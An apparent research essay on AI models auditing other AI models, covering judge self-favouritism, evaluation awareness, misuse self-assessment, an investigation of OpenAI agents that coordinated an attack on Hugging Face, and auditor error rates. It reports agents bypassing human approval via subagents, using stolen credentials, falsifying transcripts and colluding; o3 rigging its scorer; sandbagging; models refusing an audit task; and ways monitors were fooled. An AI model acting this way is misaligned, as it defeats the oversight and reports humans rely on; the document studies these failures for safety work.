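Anthropic had previously used a version of an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of models grading their own output favourably. But Mythos Preview was much better at the job, drawing out more worrying behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore audited Mythos Preview twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself in both roles.

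The two audits differed in their particular findings but reached the same overall comparison between models. No measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model in one audit and significantly better in the other. Anthropic saw no sign that the model had favoured itself.

This is good evidence against strong favouritism, though a model could give itself somewhat higher marks without reversing any comparison. It is much weaker evidence that the marks are right, because Opus 4.6 is also a Claude model and may make the same mistakes.

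Anthropic also tested for favouritism directly. It took transcripts in which a weaker model carried out tasks, sometimes misbehaving, and asked other models to score how safely it had acted. The instructions said either that Claude had written the transcript or that another developer's model had. Any difference between the two scores must come from the label:

| Model doing the scoring | Favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's |
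|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points out of 10 |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

The strongest models therefore pass. To see what passing proves, suppose that a judge's score for a transcript is the sum of three parts: the mark it deserves, *m*, the judge's error about that kind of behaviour, *e*, and a bonus for the supposed author, *b*. The test compares two scores for the same transcript:

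(*m* + *e* + *b*Claude) − (*m* + *e* + *b*other) = *b*Claude − *b*other

Comparing the judge's scores under the two labels cancels the error *e*, however large it is. Suppose the transcript shows an assistant approving a retirement plan that counts a pension twice. The response deserves 3 out of 10, but the judge shares the assistant's belief that worried users need reassurance and gives it 8. If the judge gives it 8 under both labels, the comparison shows no favouritism, but the score is still five points too high. A real audit of a Claude model would contain this error wherever the judge and the tested model shared the belief.

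The test also provides little evidence about whether a judge would recognise and favour its own style without a label, because Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the judges to prevent this from affecting the result.

Using judge models from other companies is a partial remedy. Anthropic used Petri to compare an earlier version of Mythos Preview with other developers' models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all graded the transcripts, and Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on the safety measures. The published scores are averages of the three judges, so readers can't tell whether the Claude judge was more generous than the others. Agreement among all three would be better evidence than agreement between two Claude models, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many mistakes too.

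### A review of the Sonnet 5 assessment

For the card on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had a model check the company's own account of its findings. Claude Mythos Preview compared the section on alignment with internal material, and Anthropic printed its review. Mythos Preview reported no material misrepresentations, but it raised several points:

- The draft did not fully reflect a pattern of "approval-shortcutting", in which Sonnet 5 got around the need for human approval.
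- Staff had recorded a broader set of regressions on narrow kinds of harm than the text conveyed, although a figure showed them all.
- One passage was gentler than the internal version, which the reviewer considered within an author's normal discretion.
- The draft left out a point in Sonnet 5's favour, that most of the bad behaviour in the audit had appeared only under deliberate pressure.

The published card does describe the first problem. Sonnet 5 sometimes created subagents (models working under its direction) to approve its own work.

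The printed review is a revised version. Mythos Preview's first version raised a minor concern that the section omitted two regressions on guidelines for messages to suicidal users. It also raised a concern that the section gave too little attention to the model leaking confidential information. A person then briefly discussed the section's intended scope with Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the guidelines outside that scope, and Mythos Preview concluded after further investigation that leaks had not increased overall. Anthropic disclosed both changes, so readers can judge them. Still, a review is less independent if the reviewer revises it after talking to the organisation under review.

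A model is well suited to checking a published account against internal findings, because it can compare the two and point to specific differences. But this check takes the internal findings as given. Mythos Preview had also been the judge in the Sonnet 5 audit, so if its standard was wrong, the error would appear in both the internal findings and the published account, and the two would still match.

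### Why the auditors come from the same family

Critics of the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 object that most of the evaluators are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Critics of the Opus 4.8 card argue that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but they don't conclude that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic uses its own models as investigators mainly because of their capability. A weak investigator can't create a convincing scenario or find a subtle fault, so replacing Mythos Preview with a less capable model from another company might make the audit more independent but less likely to find anything. Anthropic also gives its investigators a library of material on how staff use Claude and lets them copy the company's real code into tests. A developer might hesitate to give another company's model the same access.

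These audits also involve more text than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to get through that many.

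The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is only a small test of the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the chance was probably higher here because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

Showing that model judges agree with human readers would be a stronger defence of using them. People would have to read transcripts that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, before seeing its scores. These disclosures come from one company, so they don't show how OpenAI or Google choose judges for their own audits.

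In the Sonnet 5 audit, the judge scored almost every transcript on every measure, so a conversation about personal finance received a score for political propaganda. Anthropic warns that absolute scores are hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models.

If a judge makes the same error about two models, the error cancels in the comparison, as it did in the test with labels. It doesn't cancel if training has moved the newer model closer to what the judge scores highly, just as polishing shaped Hubble's mirror to match the faulty corrector used to test it. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. In the Mythos Preview assessment, no test except the review of training itself used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. Anthropic also wrote the rubric for the judge's main measure of misalignment independently of Claude's constitution, the document that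 guides the model's training.

Audits by models from the same family can detect faults, although nobody knows what share of them. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit, but in September it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1. A check in which the model simply scored itself by whatever objective it pursued could not have produced the September result.

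### Mythos 5.2 and tests that look like tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, which again includes an automated behavioural audit, along with a section on self-serving bias and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

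Anthropic now also examines the model's internal activity during an audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

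Unlike reading transcripts, this method can reveal something the model never put into words. But the judge may also misread the internal evidence, and awareness of a test can affect a choice without making it better or worse. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it takes 43% of the audit to be a test, the audit will show misbehaviour in 0.57% of cases, just over half the true rate. The difference would be larger if the scenarios it recognised as tests were mostly the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour. A better judge would not correct the error, because the model would have behaved well in the scenarios it recognised.

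### Claude checks conversations for misuse

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that has Claude assess real conversations rather than staged ones. Just after Claude replies in each conversation, a short added instruction prompts it to assess the conversation for misuse. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

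The system adds less than 2% to the computation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). It adds so little because the computer still holds its calculations for the conversation in memory, so Claude doesn't have to read everything again. The assessments also improve as the models do. In tests the report describes on models of four sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

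On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is another automated judge, so these figures measure agreement with it and would not include any kind of misuse that both systems miss.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 describes one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the system also led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate investment scams.

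Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the classifier is always right. In a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. About 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, compared with 0.1% of conversations chosen at random. Anthropic also groups the flags by customer every night, so an account with many serious flags stands out.

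If the check doesn't flag a conversation, the chance that it is harmful would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%. That figure is useful evidence about ordinary users, but it holds only if skilled attackers don't evade the check more often than others do. When researchers tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. Attackers could see which messages triggered a block and reword them. Anthropic therefore runs the check in the background, where users get no such feedback.

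The same model writes both the answer and the assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate filter understands less of a conversation but is isolated from whatever argument persuaded the main model to cooperate. Claude still has that argument in its context when it assesses the exchange. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports a similar problem with a monitor that flagged about 50% of a model's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only 1% when it could. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't bypass by arguing.

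The standard used in the assessments also comes from the Claude family. Mythos Preview applied Anthropic's safety rules to produce the training examples, and later training rewarded Claude partly for assigning priorities close to those of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview misapplied a rule, Claude would probably learn to make the same mistake. People who read the flagged conversations can find some of these errors, but not those that leave a harmful conversation unflagged.

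Self-assessment mainly searches for harmful requests by users, which is easier than asking a model whether its own values are wrong. An assistant that aims to please could flag every scammer who wrote to it and still not flag the retirement plan, because the user who asked about it had done nothing wrong.

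## An outside investigation that relied on one of the models involved

Anthropic chose the models that audited Claude and decided what to publish about the results. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they may have just as much text to review and far fewer people to review it. In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the misconduct they were investigating.

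That July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test began communicating through a message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and methods. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, which marks any removal that mattered to the conclusions.

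### Was the record complete?

The investigators first worked with about 280 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and private reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the attack, so nobody knew how much the search had missed. To find out, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writer's transcript for only three of those.

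OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. The messages came from a separate record, so this is good evidence that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts was nearly complete.

### Who did the reading

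Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the collection to 10,000 novels. A person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were its own. Nearly all the other transcripts came from a research model. OpenAI kept some details of that model's training confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely it is related to Sol.

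A typical search went as follows:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as deceiving people.
2. Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.
3. Another copy of Sol read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote an analysis.
4. The investigators read parts of the analysis and checked some of the excerpts themselves.

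The investigators ran twelve such searches on the full collection, and Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They also read some passages chosen at random, but they mostly saw what Sol had selected, so they could notice false alarms more easily than omissions. The same was true of Anthropic's check for sandbagging.

### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues expect that their report still contains some of Sol's errors, because they took a while to notice several others. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, which appear to have been small tests, but it missed others the investigators knew about.

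These errors show a lack of skill. A second analyst from another lineage might have exposed some of them, though models from different companies also share many mistakes. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, so the questions don't seem to be hard for everyone.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the write-up and suggested that it might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to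 giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

This looks like a shared outlook. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If Sol's training had the same effect, an analyst might treat approval from other agents as a real justification, as the attackers did, while a model of another lineage might not. But any model might absorb an agent's point of view after reading thousands of lines of its reasoning. In that case, hiding the reasoning would help more than using a model of another lineage.

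The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that deliberately misled them. They knew Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as forbidden, and they worried that Sol could become more likely to do so again if it read about this. They didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident they would have.

Using a model from another company would remove one possible motive for dishonesty, which is protecting a related model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for other models. It did not report this for the other three models tested, including GPT-5.5. The experiments measured behaviour such as supporting an agent that expressed distress, not honesty in an audit. An unrelated model could also mislead people for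 some other reason.

Sol's possible dishonesty matters most where the report describes something as rare or absent. Sol's searches found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding their actions from people, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but a dishonest analyst could have reported the same thing. The report is therefore more reliable about what the agents did, since people could read the passages Sol pointed to, than about what they didn't do.

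### Could they have done it another way?

Wijk and colleagues argue that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The amount of text supports this claim, since the three of them would have needed about nine years to read it even if each had read a novel's worth of it every day.

This justifies using a model, though not necessarily Sol. But another company's model would have had to read the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI guarded closely. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI let them quote only thirty excerpts. Another model might also have refused the work. Sol's own cybersecurity filters interfered at first, until OpenAI provided access without them.

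Better instructions reduced some of Sol's errors, and the investigators revised theirs as they went. They also checked some results against known answers. For example, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. They could not check the agents' motives this way, because nobody could supply a list of the true ones.

### Testing auditors against human labels

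Hall and Thompson (2026) examined these doubts that October in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used MALT, a METR collection of agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. The labels gave them reference answers for checking the auditors' judgements, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked. They repeated METR's earlier tests with newer models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task.

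The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and for sandbagging. The best auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of the innocent transcripts.

Some cases were easy to judge. In one, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept every submission. Every auditor recognised this as cheating.

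The sandbagging figure needs more caution because researchers typically produce sandbagging transcripts by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier auditing game, in which auditors could not reliably identify models fine-tuned to underperform. An auditor that catches 80% of one kind of sandbagging may therefore catch far less of another.

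### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

As in the example of Claude's misuse checks, most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare enough. Suppose an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 80% of misbehaviour and checks 100,000 transcripts:

| How common misbehaviour is | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
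| 1 in 100 | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

At 1 case in 1,000, people would have to investigate about 63 alarms for each real case, and they would still miss a fifth of the cases. Catching all of them wouldn't help much, because there would be 100 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

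A second auditor could check the 5,075 flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first auditor's, it would flag 64 real cases and about 250 innocent ones, so about 20% of the transcripts it flagged would be real cases. If both auditors tended to misjudge the same innocent behaviour, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

Hall and Thompson conclude that catching nearly every case of misbehaviour with AI auditors is not yet possible at an acceptable cost, but that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Estimating this also becomes difficult when misbehaviour is rare. If 1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, the auditor flags 5.075% of transcripts, compared with 5% if none do. Someone who had measured the false-alarm rate as 5% when it was really 5.1% could conclude that misbehaviour had occurred when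 there was none.

In the Hugging Face investigation, more than half of the agents on the message board had joined the attack, so false alarms were a smaller problem when identifying the agents that took part. They mattered more in the search for agents that had considered alerting people, where Sol flagged ten examples and only three to six were real. The investigators could look at each example because there were so few.

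Training can reduce an auditor's false alarms, although the wrong reward increases them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behaviour or a planted fault. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used targets with no planted fault for half of the training. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%, and it became better at investigating. An auditor can thus be too harsh or, like Sol, too charitable, depending partly on its training.

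### Auditors from the same company

Hall and Thompson left open whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, and said they were starting to study it. Related experiments from 2026 mostly find some favouritism:

- In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own model family when they scored the handling of customer complaints. GPT-5 did so much less than the others.
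- *CAREBench* (2026) reports that judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable on child-safety grounds if it came from their own family.
- In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge scored agents more generously than a GPT judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is closer to an audit because the researchers planted errors in scientific papers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judged whether an AI reviewer had found each error. When the judges split two to one, the one from the reviewer's own family dissented about a quarter of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This doesn't settle whether judges favor reviewers from their own family, because a lenient judge would dissent less often when the other two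 thought the reviewer had found the error, and more often when they thought it hadn't.

How material is presented to the auditor may matter more than who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own than when a user presents it. According to *Self-attribution bias*, a post about the same work, models showed little leniency towards their own code when the conversation didn't present it as theirs. An investigator can avoid this bias by presenting a transcript as someone else's.

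This wouldn't correct a standard that is too lenient towards everyone. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and asked them to score the same stories. The models' characters affected their scores, but they favoured their own character or family only slightly. If Sol accepts approval from other agents as an excuse, it would probably excuse another company's agents too, and a test for favouritism wouldn't reveal the problem. To detect it, researchers would need to give Sol and an unrelated auditor the same human-labelled transcripts from several companies' models and compare what each missed.

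## Ways of making a check independent

A model from another company would have differed from Sol in some ways and probably resembled it in others. Ghanem lists six things that a system and its checker can share, each to a greater or lesser degree:

| What they may share | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both learned from the same public text or code | They have the same idea of what is normal |
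| Lineage | Both descend from one set of base weights | They make nearly the same errors, and a trick that fools one often fools the other |
| Training procedure | One developer trained both and used the same tests | They have the same habits, and the checker may favour its own kind of output |
| Toolchain | Both use the same instructions, search tools or test software | One faulty setting affects both |
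| Method of verification | Both judge by learned patterns | The checker overlooks the mistakes that the system tends to make |
| What the check is made against | Both rely on the same specification | Any error in the specification passes |

A copy of the pleasing assistant given the same instructions shares all six with the original. Changing one of them can remove only the errors that come from it.

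### Another developer's model, or a fresh conversation

A judge from another developer was trained differently and usually has different base weights, unless both companies built on the same open model. But both will have learned from much of the same public text. Ghanem cites work by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models wrote about 331,000 programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and models from different companies made broadly the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues similarly found that such models often choose the same wrong answers in exams.

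A cheaper option is to use the same model in a new conversation, where it can't see how the first copy reasoned. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared the two options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from written specifications and wrote its own tests for them. Two verifiers then wrote separate tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. One was Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh conversation and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services that contained 46 planted faults:

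| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, the builder | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

The builder's programs were correct, but its tests did not cover everything the programs got right. For example, one service had to remember certain details for each user, even after the user logged out and back in. Two planted faults tied these details to a single login. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the fresh copy caught them in 6 of 10 opportunities.

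A fresh conversation helps when the first copy overlooked something. But it uses the same weights, so it keeps any standard the model learned in training. A fresh copy of the people-pleasing assistant would still tend to reassure the user.

The result for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against using another developer's model. Sion and April tested only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may just be worse at writing tests. A checker of different lineage should be most useful for catching the builder's own characteristic mistakes, but other people and models had written all 46 faults in this test.

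The experiment's toolchain also had a fault. The software that ran the tests gave them no inputs, so any test that needed an input failed on every program, including the correct ones. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. The fault affected both the GPT-5.5 and Claude verifiers, so changing the model did not protect against it. It was discovered after the builder refused to change its code and explained why the tests had failed.

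### Deterministic tools and proofs

Some tools check a program without using anything learned from data. A sanitiser, for instance, reports when a running program reads memory it shouldn't. It shares none of a language model's learned tendencies, so it is fully independent of the model for this kind of fault. A proof can cover more. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. Ghanem points out that the proof still assumes that the compiler, hardware and start-up code work properly, and that the specification is right.

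A person has to check the last of these assumptions. For example, one of Sion and April's requirements is that users can read only the documents they own. A tool could confirm that the program enforces this, but somebody still has to decide whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. Sion and April had used this question as an example of what a person should settle, and none of their verifiers raised it.

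Ordinary programs can check some of an AI assistant's work. They can add up pensions, count words, or report that an agent changed a file without permission, and they are reliable even if every available judge model favors flattery. But a program can only check what someone has managed to specify, and no one has managed to specify when reassurance is bad advice.

### A written standard

Developers can also write the standard down in ordinary language, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude. A judge then has to compare behaviour with words that people chose, so it relies less on its own unstated preferences, and anyone who disputes a verdict can point to the text.

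The judge still has to interpret the text. Suppose the document requires an assistant to be honest and to care about users' wellbeing. A judge inclined to please people might put a worried user's wellbeing first and pass the reassuring answer about the retirement plan. If the developer trained the judge and the assistant on the same document in the same way, they will probably make the same mistakes in reading it. Judges can also ignore a clear passage, as the models in *TASTE* did with a warning in their rubric.

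The closest measurements of how often models misread a written standard come from software. Sion and April gave their verifiers specifications with only ten requirements each. Leaving aside the toolchain error, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests rejected a correct program. Most of these tests required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. A document about values leaves far more open, so models are likely to misread it more often.

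A model can help by finding unclear passages in advance. When the verifiers worked from the specification alone, they reported at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points vague in one service, and the Claude verifier asked about two of them in most runs, while the builder never raised either. Before a judge reads any transcripts, a developer could have it list the ambiguities in a constitution for people to resolve.

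### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, whereas the methods so far judge what it writes or does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic considers this work increasingly urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for hidden aims, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test.

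Researchers can read a model's internal activity without relying on its self-reports, but someone has to decide which activity counts as bad. Suppose they build a detector from the difference between a model's activity when it lies and when it tells the truth. The detector might expose an assistant that noticed the pension error and hid it. It would probably miss one that sincerely considers reassurance the best answer, because that assistant isn't lying. Researchers could build a detector for flattery too, but they would need examples that somebody had labelled as flattery.

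Some of the tools are models, including ones that translate internal activity into text. They can mistranslate, and if developers build them from the model under test, they share its lineage. Tools that alter a model's activity can also mislead auditors. The one in AuditBench made models confess to faults they didn't have. Anthropic already bases some working monitors on the translation tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

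### People as the last oracle

All these methods leave some questions for people to answer, such as whether the specification is right or which behaviour counts as flattery. Ghanem argues that this is unavoidable, because the people a system is meant to serve are entitled to decide what it should do, even though they can be wrong.

One advantage of human checkers is that they learned differently from models. Ghanem cites experiments with images altered to fool image-recognition systems. The same images misled people far less often, and only when they had very little time to look. But people share biases with one another. Knight and Leveson's students, for example, wrote programs with the same faults. People may also like being flattered, and if so, their ratings will favour an assistant that pleases them.

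Time is another limit. In practice people mostly read what a model has selected for them, often along with its verdict.

Reading a model's verdict first can make a reviewer repeat the model's errors. Suppose a judge model passes 20 faulty transcripts, and a reviewer working alone would catch 14 of them. If the same reviewer sees "no fault found" first and accepts it half the time without checking, they would catch only 7, and the number of faulty transcripts that both miss would rise from 6 to 13.

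Ghanem reports that Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training does not fix this. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on a machine's answers when they did this. Ghanem also suggests planting known faults in the material reviewers check, to keep them alert, and tracking how often they overrule the model. If the model makes errors and a reviewer never overrules it, the review adds nothing. No one has yet tested how much the order of reading changes the overlap between a person's errors and a model's.

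### Separate organisations

Engineers have long tried to make checks independent by having a separate organisation do them. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers did not build the system. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and how, and financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget. Together, these protect checkers from pressure and from the builder's assumptions about its own work.

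Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still use the same language model. An auditing firm might have its own staff, management and funding but use Claude to review code that Claude wrote. When the standard was written, separate organisations meant separate minds, though even then their mistakes overlapped.

The Hugging Face investigation came close to this, since the outside investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Sion and April propose extra rules for checks that models carry out: the builder's software should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and nobody should reward the verifier for passing a program. These rules deal with control and incentives, but two models could meet them and still miss the same errors.

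### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Evaluators outside a company usually see only what it gives them. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to employees'. In nuclear power, banking and meat production, governments already station inspectors at companies or send them in.

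An early trial suggests that outsiders can find problems that staff have overlooked. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could disguise where an agent's activity came from, that a bug had left agents working under other agents unmonitored, and that simple tricks could fool the monitors. Finding these problems took access and a different person looking, but not better judgement about values.

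Access during training matters because some problems may not show in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% early in one phase of training to over 20% later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

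In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

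| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
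| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are better than needing OpenAI's approval to publish, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

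By early December the scope of Apollo's assignment was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could still find a serious fault in that part, but finding none would be little evidence about the rest of the model's training or about other models.

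Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let a company withhold information only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Concerns about Hubble's mirror reached a manager at Perkin-Elmer but went no further.

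### Measuring independence

Two checkers can have different owners or names and still make the same mistakes. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of system and checker with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the system's own faults divided by its miss rate on planted faults. A tester also needs fault-free examples to make sure the checker doesn't simply reject everything.

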